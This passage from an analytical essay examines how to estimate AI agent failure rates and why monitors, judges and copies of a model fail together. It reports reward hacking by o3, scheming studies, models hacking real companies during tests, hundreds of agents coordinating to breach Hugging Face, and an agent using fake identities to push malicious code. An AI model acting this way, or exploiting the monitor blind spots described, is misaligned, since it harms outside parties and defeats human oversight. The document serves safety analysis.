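| Number List Steganography (HCAST) | 6 | 18 | 33% |
| File Recovery (HCAST) | 2 | 6 | 33% |
| All other HCAST runs | 0 | 1,063 | 0% |

If each task or task family counts as one input, these figures imply a ρ of 0.3 for HCAST and 0.6 for RE-Bench, though both are rough estimates because they depend on a handful of tasks. The zeros are also less certain than the other counts. On RE-Bench, METR read every run only for the three tasks where a suspiciously high score had already exposed cheating, and on HCAST it relied on another model to select runs for people to read.

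METR ran the Optimize LLM Foundry task 20 times with each of four added instructions, and the wording made little difference. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task as intended, had almost no effect, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs. A developer who had seen a single failure on this task would have been right to expect many more, even with the prompt reworded.

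Other changes to a prompt matter a great deal. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports on fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o that sometimes gave misaligned answers to everyday questions. They did so more often when the prompt also contained something related to programming, such as a code template. The paper plots each question separately and warns that the overall average can hide failures specific to particular questions.

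In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios in which an agent has a harmless task and could also scheme, that is, covertly pursue a goal its users don't share. They tested five models, changing one condition in the prompt at a time. Giving the agent a long-term goal, such as its own preservation, had the largest effect and led all five models to scheme at high rates. Telling the agent that someone was monitoring its actions, though not its reasoning, made several models scheme more.

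These results show which conditions raise the rate, but the rates themselves do not apply to ordinary traffic. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one of four models had schemed in it when the prompt contained both a long-term goal and a hint to pursue it, so they selected for inputs that were likely to elicit scheming.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how much a model's response to the same request varies between samples. Larsen sent each of 876 harmful requests 20 times to each of four small open models, varying the random seed and the temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is). A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label. The rest, about three quarters on average, received the same label all 20 times.

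Most requests therefore looked like inputs to version B, with an outcome that hardly changed between samples. A minority were in between, and these were concentrated in certain topics. Nearly 90% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable by Larsen's measure, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

Some of this variation comes from the judge, not the models. Two judges gave the same label to 89% of answers, and 5% to 12% of requests changed label even at temperature zero, where the model should produce nearly the same text each time. Twenty samples also can't establish that an elicitation probability is zero, because an input that fails one time in ten has a 12% chance of producing no failures in 20 tries. Jones and colleagues found many queries with elicitation probabilities below 1% but not zero, including requests for instructions on making dangerous substances, which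 the model nearly always refused. They use the highest of these probabilities to forecast failures in much larger deployments.

More capable models may be more likely to repeat an error across samples. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, had five models read the openings of 250 games of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and work out which signalling convention each player was using. They drew four samples from each model for each game. Where the transcript contained evidence about a player, GPT-5.4-mini misidentified that player's convention 32% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 11% of the time. But when one GPT-5.4-mini sample was wrong, the other three were all wrong too in 41% of cases, compared with 78% for Opus 5.5.

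That implies a ρ of at least 0.75 for Opus 5.5 on this task. The model no longer made most of the errors that varied between samples, but it still made those that every copy makes. When it reasoned for longer, producing 13 times as much text per answer, its copies agreed in their mistakes as closely as before. These mistakes were misreadings in a game, and nobody has shown that misconduct follows the same pattern. If it does, a better model will fail less often, but each failure will be more likely to recur on the same input.

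### Effective sample size

Variation between inputs also determines how much a developer can infer from a clean test record. Suppose a developer tests a version on 100 inputs, samples each one 100 times, and sees no failure in 10,000 episodes. If those episodes were independent draws from the traffic, the "rule of three", which puts the 95% upper bound on the rate at about 3/n after zero events in n trials, would give a bound of about 3 in 10,000.

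The episodes are not independent draws from the traffic, because each input appears 100 times. Someone who samples an input once learns much of what there is to know about it, and further samples add less and less. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household. They correct for it with the effective sample size,

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of samples per input. With ρ = 0.3 the denominator is 1 + 99 × 0.3, or 30.7, so the 10,000 episodes count as about 326. The upper bound rises to 3/326, or roughly 9 in 1,000, which is about thirty times as high.

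| ρ | Effective sample size of the 10,000 episodes | 95% upper bound after zero events |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.3 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 5,025 | 0.6 in 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 917 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 326 | 9 in 1,000 |
| 0.6 | 166 | 18 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 30 in 1,000 |

More samples of the same inputs would hardly help. However large m gets, each input contributes at most 1/ρ effective observations, so with ρ at 0.3 the 100 inputs contribute at most 333. If the developer instead drew 10,000 different inputs from the traffic and ran each one once, the episodes would count as 10,000 effective observations. Repeated sampling is still the right way to estimate the elicitation probability of a particular input, such as one that has already failed.

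Kaur points out that the formula describes how clustering affects the variance of an average, and that putting n_eff into a bound for zero events is a first-order approximation. Kaur recommends modeling the spread of elicitation probabilities directly. With ρ = 0.3, the bound depends on the shape of that spread. If a few inputs fail 30% of the time and the others never fail, the bound is again about 9 in 1,000. If the probabilities follow a Beta distribution, it is about 3 in 1,000, because more of the risk lies in inputs that fail only occasionally, and 100 samples would probably have exposed some of them. That is still ten times the bound for independent episodes.

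A harder problem is that ρ can't be estimated from zero events, because the measured failure rates are all zero and show no variation. Bay and Yearick similarly warn that, on maths benchmarks, the usual estimator of ρ breaks down if the model always or never solves many of the problems. The developer has to use a value of ρ from another behaviour or try a range of values. In this example, varying ρ from 0 to 1 changes the bound by a factor of a hundred.

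The values available to borrow mostly concern other things than misconduct:

- In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models mention people by name, four models answered 120 prompts five times each. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258, and the 2,400 answers counted as 407.
- On school and competition maths, Bay and Yearick find values between 0.41 and 0.61 for two Llama models.
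- When a model rates the same item ten times, the correlation lies between 0.50 and 0.93, according to *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025). Ten ratings are then worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

None of these values is near zero, and neither are the rough values from METR's counts of cheating. A developer with no better information would do well to start from 0.3 or higher.

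Published safety results seldom include the data needed to make the correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. A reader can estimate that between 0.3% and 3.1% of prompts are vulnerable, but can't calculate the share of harmful responses, which is closer to what users would experience.

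Some researchers count by prompt rather than by output. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups each test prompt with its paraphrases and all the outputs they produced, and counts each group as one unit. For one of its measurements, counting each output separately would have overstated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

Inputs can resemble each other without being identical, so paraphrases belong in the group. Test designers often write many prompts from a few templates, and Kaur shows that even a weak correlation between prompts from the same template matters. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, the effective sample size is 29% of the number of prompts.

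No correction for clustering can make up for test inputs that differ from the traffic. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with about 9,000 real user queries. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. A clean result on such a set puts no limit on the failure rate in ordinary use unless the developer has some reason to think that the two go together. (Kaur adds that the prompts may still resemble real attacks, for which no large public collection exists.)

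### One version is one observation

Everything so far concerns a single model version, for which data can be plentiful. A developer with a billion episodes a week can learn how often a version shows a visible behaviour, on which inputs, and how reliably a failure repeats. The hundredfold jump in the Beta example applies to a version's first days, when the record is short and the prior still strongly affects the estimate.

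People also use one copy's failure to draw conclusions about AI models in general, and for those conclusions each version counts as only one observation. The formula for effective sample size shows why when episodes are grouped by version instead of by input. A billion episodes of one version can give a very precise estimate of its failure rate, but they give no information about how much the rate differs between versions.

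In Larsen's measurements, 27.3% of requests to the Llama model changed label, and a sample of 876 requests puts that figure between 24% and 30%. The average across all four models was 25%. If those models were a random sample of small open models, the estimated average for all such models would be between 18% and 32%, even though Larsen collected 70,080 responses. More responses from the same four models would not narrow that range much.

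The four models were not a random sample either. Two came from the same developer, and researchers usually test the models they can get. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, gave 225 short scenarios to 20 models. In its statistics, it explicitly treated the scenarios as a sample, but not the models.

METR based its conclusion that reward hacking was a general phenomenon on similar behaviour in o3, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three versions from two developers support that conclusion better than any number of further o3 runs could have, although the three are probably not fully independent because developers train their models in similar ways. Repeated runs of one version are also limited evidence for forecasting the next version, whose failure rate may be quite different.

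Even reactors of the same design differ, so a hundred of them gave the nuclear programme many partly separate observations of how plants behave. A developer with a million copies of one model version has far more operating experience than the reactor fleet ever had, but all of it comes from one set of weights, so it covers only one system.

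## Safeguards that fail together with the model they check

Developers of AI agents often use another language model as a safeguard to read the agent's commands and block those it classifies as harmful. The conditional accident probability of a near miss then depends on how likely this monitor is to fail to block a harmful command, given that the agent has mistakenly issued it.

That probability can be far higher than the miss rate a developer finds in testing. Suppose a monitor misses 1 in 100 test commands that testers wrote to be destructive. In operation, it has to judge commands that the agent treated as reasonable. If the monitor runs the same model as the agent, whatever misled the agent may mislead the monitor too. The developer therefore needs to know the monitor's miss rate on the agent's own failures.

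### Two agents with the same model

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured how often two agents fail on the same task. They ran 18,000 missions from retail and finance, such as applying a refund policy or checking a payment against a limit. One agent did its part and handed the result to another. Code checked each agent's work against fixed rules, so no model's judgement affected the scores.

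In a third of the missions, both agents ran Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. The first agent failed 39.4% of these missions and the second failed 37.2%. If the failures were independent, both agents would fail in 14.6% of missions. Both actually failed in 36.3%, so

P(second fails, given that the first failed) = 0.363 / 0.394 ≈ 0.92.

In the other missions, the second agent ran either a smaller model from the same vendor or a model from Google:

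| Second agent's model | Fails overall | Fails after the first failed | Fails after the first succeeded | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B (same model) | 37.2% | 92.0% | 1.4% | 784 |
| Ministral 8B (same vendor) | 50.8% | 97.2% | 20.8% | 131 |
| Gemma 3 12B (different vendor) | 36.9% | 87.3% | 6.0% | 107 |

Ministral 8B failed most often after the first agent failed, but it is a weaker model that failed half the missions anyway. The odds ratio corrects for this by comparing the odds of failure after the first agent failed with the odds after it succeeded. Changing the model lowered the ratio from 784 to 131. Changing the vendor as well lowered it to 107, but that further drop is within sampling error, so it shows no clear difference. Bhardwaj and colleagues tried only one replacement model of each kind, so they do not claim that vendors never matter.

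A failed first agent also hands over bad work, which could make the second agent fail even if they shared no weakness. To check this, the researchers ran other missions in which the agents worked without seeing each other's output. For one pair of Mistral Small copies, both failed in 83% to 85% of the missions where either did, compared with 90% when one handed its work to the other. Without the handoff, the two copies failed about equally often, so when one failed, the other did too about 91% of the time. Bad handovers therefore can't be the main reason the agents fail together.

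The kind of task might explain why copies of Mistral Small agree so closely. The missions came from only six generators, and the copies will agree this much if the model nearly always fails some kinds of task and hardly ever fails the rest. The 92% is also not a monitor's miss rate, because nobody asked the second agent to look for the first one's mistakes.

These models were small and failed often. In a further test, Grok 4.5 went first and failed only 33 of 1,901 missions, but Mistral Small also failed all 33. Mistral Small failed 5.9% of missions overall, so if the failures were independent, we would expect about two joint failures. Multiplying the failure rates understated joint failures by a factor of about 17, compared with 2.5 when both agents ran Mistral Small. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn against comparing the strength of association across such different failure rates. Still, the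 rarer two failures are, the further a shared cause can raise their joint rate above the product of their individual rates.

In these handoffs, both agents had to succeed, so failing on the same missions helped. They completed 59.7% of missions, compared with the 38.1% expected if their failures were independent. With safeguards, shared failures make accidents more likely, because an accident happens only when all the safeguards fail.

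### Why separately written programs fail together

Software engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, which dates from the late 1970s, several teams write a program from one specification and the system uses the majority output. The method assumes that separately written programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, and the researchers ran the programs on a million random inputs. Individually the programs were extremely reliable, but they failed together on far more inputs than independence predicts. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson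 Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. Eckhardt and Lee explained this kind of result by pointing out that some inputs are difficult for every programmer.

The earlier formula for the probability of a second failure, E[θ] + Var(θ) / E[θ], applies here if θ is the probability that a newly written program fails on a given input, with the average and variance taken across inputs. Suppose 1% of inputs each cause half of all programs to fail, and the rest cause no failures. The average program then fails on 0.5% of inputs, but two programs fail together on 0.25%, which is 100 times the rate expected if they failed independently. If one program fails on an input, the other has a 50% chance of failing on it too.

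Littlewood and Miller extended this explanation to programs written by different methods, which may find different inputs hard. The same reasoning covers an AI model and its safeguard. If m and s are their failure probabilities on a given input,

P(safeguard fails, given that the model failed) = E[s] + Cov(m, s) / E[m].

The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both the model and the safeguard, and zero if their difficulties are unrelated. It is negative if the safeguard works best where the model does worst. Such a safeguard does better than an independent one, so a developer should look for a safeguard whose hard inputs differ from the model's.

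In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. At least two programs failed on the same input for 429 of a million random inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. One very bad program accounts for most of the 115. Among the 13 Pascal programs, there were 419 such inputs, compared with fewer than three expected under independence.

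Most of these failures came from one geometric mistake. Part of the task was to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several coding tools. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 55% of pairs from different tools failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of pairs from the same tool.

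The published counts are consistent with about 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. In that case, when one program fails on such an input, about 17 of the other 47, or 36%, fail on it too. The average program fails on only 0.04% of all inputs, so using that figure for the chance that a second program also fails would underestimate it by a factor of about 900.

Shared difficulty also explains most of the joint errors that Beaumaster and Schrater found in the card game Hanabi. Depending on the model, three copies all misread the same player between 3.5 and 18.6 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. They then calculated how often this would happen if only the difficulty of each player and the accuracy of each model mattered, and got between 3.8 and 11.2 times the independent rate. For the two least accurate models, difficulty fully explained the joint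 errors. For Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate, all three copies were wrong 1.66 times as often as calculated, so they also shared weaknesses specific to that model.

A more accurate monitor therefore adds less protection than its accuracy suggests. Where the transcript contained evidence about a player, Opus 5.5 made about a third as many errors as GPT-5.4-mini. If the copies' errors had been independent, the probability that all three were wrong would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%, but it actually fell from 16% to 9%.

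### Monitors from different model families

Using different models removes only the blind spots that are specific to one model. In the Hanabi test, all three members of a team misread a player 7.5% of the time when the team combined three different Claude models, compared with 9.0% when it was three copies of Opus 5.5. The mixed teams did better even though their members were less accurate on average, but their rate would have been about 0.5% if the members' errors were independent.

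Researchers have more data on AI judges, language models that grade other models' output much as a monitor does. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors.

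*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labels for online shopping data, measures how correlated the errors of pairs of judges are. The correlation was 0.53 for judges from the same family and 0.34 for judges from different families. Using different families lowered the correlation, but much of it remained.

The formula for rerunning a failed input also applies to two monitors. If each monitor misses a share s of destructive commands and their misses have correlation φ, the second misses a share s + φ(1 − s) of the commands that the first missed.

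Take the earlier example of an agent that issues 10,000 destructive commands a week, and suppose that two AI monitors, each missing 1 in 100, are its only safeguards:

| Correlation between misses | Second misses after the first missed | Near misses with one monitor failing, per week | Accidents per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 198 | 1 |
| 0.34 (different families) | 35% | 131 | 35 |
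| 0.53 (same family) | 53% | 93 | 53 |
| 0.92 (same model, two-agent handoff) | 92% | 17 | 92 |

Each monitor misses 100 commands a week in every row. As the correlation rises, more of those misses fall on the same commands, so there are fewer near misses and more accidents. A developer who saw only 17 near misses a week might conclude that the monitors were working well.

The correlations in the table come from tasks on which the models erred often, and nobody has shown that they hold for commands a monitor misses once in a hundred times. But they show that a developer can't assume a correlation near zero just because two monitors come from different companies.

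A developer could instead choose a monitor by measuring how much it differs from the agent's model. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from each of 38 models. They measured how similar two models are by how much better their answers compress together than separately, after correcting for character frequency. They then checked how often the models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks.

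Models that differed more by this measure shared fewer errors. On a scale where 0 means no more shared errors than chance, the average fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. The association is modest (a rank correlation of −0.216 after controlling for ability and similarity of meaning), and even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance. A more obvious measure, how far apart the answers are in meaning, was almost unrelated to shared errors. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether choosing models this way makes a group more reliable.

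### Different roles and different evidence

A safeguard can run the same model as the agent but do a different job. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) examines programs that language models wrote for tasks such as playing the video game Seaquest and adjusting the capacity of an online service. Some of the programs included checks meant to raise an alarm when something went wrong. In one test, a change in capacity made all 35 programs fail, and 11 of the 18 with their own checks raised no alarm.

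When the same models wrote monitors as a separate task, those monitors missed fewer failures and raised fewer false alarms than the programs' own checks. This suggests that part of the weakness comes from writing the check as part of the program, where it may rest on the same assumptions as the program. A separate monitor can look at what the program actually does.

The study also used a general monitor that combined two signals, one based on task success and the other on structural statistics. On 295 Seaquest failures, the success signal alone missed 35%, the structural signal alone missed 6%, and the two combined missed 3%. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever either signal does, independent signals would together miss about 2%, so these came close to failing independently. Combining different measures of the same behaviour may protect better than combining two models that assess it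 in the same way.

Different models can also fail together because they read the same faulty information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) analyses systems in which several AI reviewers must approve an action. If three of five reviewers have to agree, and three get their data from the same outdated source, that one fault can get an unsafe action approved, even if every reviewer runs a different model. Giving the reviewers separate data services doesn't help if those services draw on the same database.

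He and Yu prove that a group of any size can have this weakness. They also prove that adding reviewers without raising the number of approvals required never increases the number of separate faults needed to get an unsafe action through. To increase that number, a developer has to change the sources of evidence or the voting rule. These results describe how a fault could spread. He and Yu support them with simulations but do not measure how often real reviewers accept bad data.

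People provide some evidence that shared information matters. Beaumaster and Schrater analysed the predictions of several thousand volunteer forecasters. Those who had received the same training were no more likely to be wrong together than those with different training. Forecasters on the same team, who could see each other's predictions, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as people on different teams. (The teams may not have formed at random, so something other than the shared predictions could explain the difference.)

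A monitor that sees only the agent's own account of a task can also fail together with the agent. If the agent mistakenly reports that a folder contains temporary files and proposes deleting it, a monitor with different weights may approve the deletion for the same reason. The monitor needs to look in the folder to catch the mistake.

### Permission limits and human reviewers

A permission limit is ordinary code that blocks any command outside the agent's authority. It doesn't evaluate whether a command is reasonable, so an argument or misunderstanding that misleads a language model doesn't affect it. Of the safeguards considered here, it is the most plausibly independent of the model's judgement.

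A safeguard can fail on exactly the commands the agent gets wrong. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that has to free disk space on a database. The agent finds a folder of active backups, takes "active" to mean that the backups are still being made, and deletes the only usable restore points. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it, so a fixed rule does not block it.

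A permission limit usually either always blocks a particular command or always allows it, so a miss rate of 1 in 100 is an average over different commands. An agent that manages backups needs permission to delete some of them, and it will probably make many of its mistakes in the work it does most. The limit may therefore miss far more than 1 in 100 of the agent's actual errors. Developers can reduce this dependence between the agent's errors and the limit's misses by narrowing the permission, for instance by allowing deletion only when another backup exists.

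Human reviewers don't share the model's weights either, but they may read the same explanation from the agent. According to He and Yu, reviewers also start to approve carelessly when they see dozens of harmless requests an hour. People also find the same things hard. In three sets of human judgements that Beaumaster and Schrater analysed, three people were all wrong between 2.7 and 39 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

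All of these measurements concern mistakes. An agent trying to avoid oversight would tend to choose actions that its safeguards allow, so miss rates measured on ordinary mistakes would underestimate how often the safeguards miss its actions. A permission limit would still block whatever it forbids, as long as the agent could not change the limit.

### What a partly dependent safeguard is worth

Even a strongly dependent safeguard prevents some accidents. A second monitor that misses 35% of the commands the first one missed still stops almost two thirds of them. But if it missed only 1% of commands in tests, an analysis that assumes independence will wrongly count it as stopping 99%. A monitor that misses 20% of commands, whether or not the first one caught them, would protect better.

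Ron and colleagues found a clear benefit from combining programs that share bugs. They formed every possible group of three from their 48 programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs.

Voting removed failures caused by bugs that few programs had, but not those caused by the bug that many shared. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and accounted for more than half of all failures by single programs, but any two better programs could outvote it. The worst group failed on 419 inputs. If 18 programs share the geometric mistake, 31% of the groups will contain at least two of them and fail on all 419 inputs. The average number of failures per group would then match the published average almost exactly.

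*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu) reports a larger improvement. A panel of models from different families, with roles such as security auditor and database administrator, reviewed proposed changes to a computer system. A single model approved 18.5% of unsafe changes, while the panel approved 0.3%. The median delay was about 1.5 to 4 seconds. He and Yu tested their own prototype and left ambiguous cases out of the safety results. Some roles could also veto a change, so part of the improvement may come from stricter approval rules rather than the variety of models.

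None of these results justifies multiplying the miss rates of safeguards as if they were independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail, because joint failures are too rare to observe. An AI developer who sees many failures can test the assumption. Suppose an agent issues 10,000 destructive commands a week and its permission limit misses 100 of them. The developer can check how many of those 100 the monitor also misses. If the monitor misses 1% of destructive commands overall, the expected number under independence is one. If it misses 30, the conditional accident probability after the permission limit fails is 0.3, and the developer can use that figure directly.

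The developer must first find the 100 commands without relying on the monitor, for example from missing files or users' complaints. Commands that get past both safeguards raise no alarm, so if the developer counts only the commands the monitor caught, the two safeguards will appear never to fail together.

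## Many copies failing at the same time

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and on average one copy a day fails, for instance by deleting files outside its task. The copies may fail one at a time, on unrelated occasions, or 500 of them may fail on the same day once every 500 days, with no failures in between. Both patterns average one failure a day, so the estimate λ = n / T does not distinguish between them.

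The difference matters because safeguards have limited capacity. If staff can review ten flagged episodes a day, they will get to nearly every failure when failures happen one at a time, but when 500 copies fail together, 490 failures go unreviewed that day.

### Failures that come singly

The standard model for separate events is the Poisson process. Events arrive at a constant average rate, and no event makes another more or less likely. If the average is μ events a day, the probability of exactly k events in a day is

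P(k) = μ^k · e^(−μ) / k!

The formula fits a fleet that runs very many episodes, each with a small chance of failing regardless of what happens in the others. With μ = 1, there are no failures on 37% of days, one on another 37%, two on 18%, and three or more on 8%. Several failures on one day can therefore happen by chance, but ten or more on one day would happen only about once in 25,000 years.

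The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so the developer can test whether failures bunch by dividing the variance of the daily failure counts by their mean. A ratio near 1 is consistent with independent failures, while a ratio well above 1 means that failures bunch. With 100 days of counts from a Poisson process, the ratio will lie between about 0.7 and 1.3 in 95% of cases.

Identical weights do not raise this ratio by themselves. If users send unrelated requests at unrelated times, failures still occur one at a time, and they cluster only if something synchronizes them.

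### Failures that come in shocks

In a shock model, events hit a whole group at random times, and each member has some probability of failing at each hit. The 1,000 copies fit this model if the same bad input occasionally reaches all of them. If that input has an elicitation probability of 0.5, about 500 copies fail each time.

| | Failures come singly | Half the copies fail together |
|---|---|---|
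| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of the daily count | 1 | 499 |
| Days without a failure | 37% | 99.8% |
| Largest daily count to expect in 500 days | about 5 | 500 |

Most fleets will have a mixture of single failures and clusters. If clusters arrive at a rate of ν per day and K copies fail in each, the mean daily count is νE[K] and the variance is νE[K²]. So

variance / mean = E[K²] / E[K].

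The largest clusters dominate this ratio. If 99 out of 100 clusters consist of a single failure and the other involves 100 copies, the ratio is 51, even though about half of all failures are single. Dividing the number of failures by the ratio gives the effective sample size, so five shocks that each disable 500 copies produce 2,500 failures but five independent observations.

A developer can pass the test for a long time and still have a fleet that is prone to shocks. If half the failures happen singly and the other half happen in shocks that hit 250 copies every 500 days on average, a year has a 48% chance of passing without a shock. The ratio for that year would be close to 1.

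A high ratio can also have a harmless explanation, such as heavier use on weekdays. Comparing failures per million episodes within one model version removes most of that effect. Any remaining excess may come from a trigger that reaches many copies, from copies that influence one another, or from one agent whose repeated actions the developer counts as separate failures. Developers and testers disclosed examples of all three in the summer of 2026.

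### One faulty test, several developers

Irregular, a contractor, tests the hacking ability of AI models before developers release them. In one of its simulations, a model had to help a malicious employee get data out of a fictional company. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company's name matched a real domain, and that the test environment gave models internet access by mistake. In a handful of runs, models attacked the real site, which they took for part of the exercise.

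OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models did this even though the instructions said it had no internet access. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed breaches during Irregular's tests. Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reports that a Meta spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Google later confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May in a test that Irregular ran (Willison, 2026). A single mistaken domain would not explain three victims, so other faults may have contributed to Google's cases.

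The four competing developers trained these models separately, but their use of the same contractor linked the failures. The test environment was a coupling factor that affected different model versions, so the developers' disclosures are not four independent observations of how AI models behave.

An analyst testing whether failures bunch together needs the dates of the failures, because disclosure dates are a poor guide to when they happened. Google's cases dated from May, but Google disclosed them after the other three companies had disclosed theirs. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic started a review after OpenAI disclosed a different breach, at Hugging Face. Announcements bunched in late July and early August partly because one disclosure led other companies to check their records.

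Irregular says that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. That figure appears to cover its advanced simulations in general. The share may have been much higher among runs in which a model could reach the real site.

### Agents that recruited other agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how the agents came to act together, using about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of their messages.

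OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to exploit a particular software flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks often looked for ways to cheat. All the agents installed software from the same internal store, and some discovered they could leave messages there.

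The resulting message board grew quickly. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. More agents joined as OpenAI launched new batches on July 10 and 11. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

Participation in the attack rose more suddenly. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part early on July 11, when one of them showed that a way into Hugging Face's systems worked. Hundreds then dropped other projects to join. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part, and newcomers joined almost at once. About 700 agents took part in total. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group cheat on the test, and because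 they tended to help other agents.

The 90% figure covers only agents that had found the board, so it is not an elicitation probability for the model. METR also had to rely on AI agents to analyse most of the transcripts and warns that their analysis contained errors, so the exact shares are uncertain.

A shared trigger explains part of what happened. Impossible tasks led many agents to look for cheats at the same time, and about 95% of the agents in the attack ran the same internal research model. But the board had existed for more than two days before participation jumped, and the jump followed a result that one agent had shared. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

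Influence of this kind can turn one failure into a large cluster. If each failure leads to R further failures on average, the expected size of a cluster is

1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R), as long as R is below 1.

At R = 0.5 the average cluster has two failures, and at R = 0.9 it has ten. When R is above 1, a cluster can keep growing until few copies are left to join it. A message board can easily produce a high R, because a single post can reach hundreds of agents.

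The agents also achieved things together that METR thinks even a very long-running agent probably could not have achieved alone. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. Adding up what each of the 700 could have done alone would therefore underestimate the danger.

The incident had precursors. Agents were already exchanging messages through the software store on June 26, when one of them gained administrator access to it. On July 4, the agents' heavy traffic caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the store on July 6, which erased the messages, and let experiments restart on July 7. By the next afternoon, agents had set up a new message board. Hours later, an agent unaware of that board started the one most agents ended up using. OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*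 (2026) in August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from it that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

### Many actions in a few runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran hacking exercises 122 times with seven models in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, all in 10 of the runs. If the actions had been independent and spread randomly across the runs, about 18 runs would have had at least one.

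Differences between models account for some of this bunching. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, if the 17 actions had been independent, they would have occurred in about 14 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, but they occurred in only nine.

Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. When someone objected, the agent used invented identities to argue for the code. A timeline from AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) reproduces, covers 34.5 hours of this activity. AISI writes that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents".

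The ten runs were not fully independent either. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. According to OpenAI, its model reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. These agents influenced one another without exchanging messages directly, even across models from two companies. Agents in several runs also shared a trigger, a mistake in the prompt that led them to believe the task had no legitimate solution.

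The share of runs with an unsanctioned action, 8%, is more useful than the figure of 19 actions per 122 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for that share would be about 4% to 14%. Because the runs are linked, the true uncertainty is larger.

Repetition still makes an episode more serious, because each attempt gives a safeguard another chance to fail. If a reviewer misses 1 in 100 malicious changes and the misses are independent, an agent that submits ten has about a 10% chance of getting at least one through. In AISI's most serious case, a human maintainer refused the code. AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases and that the outcome depended on people being vigilant.

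### What counts as one precursor

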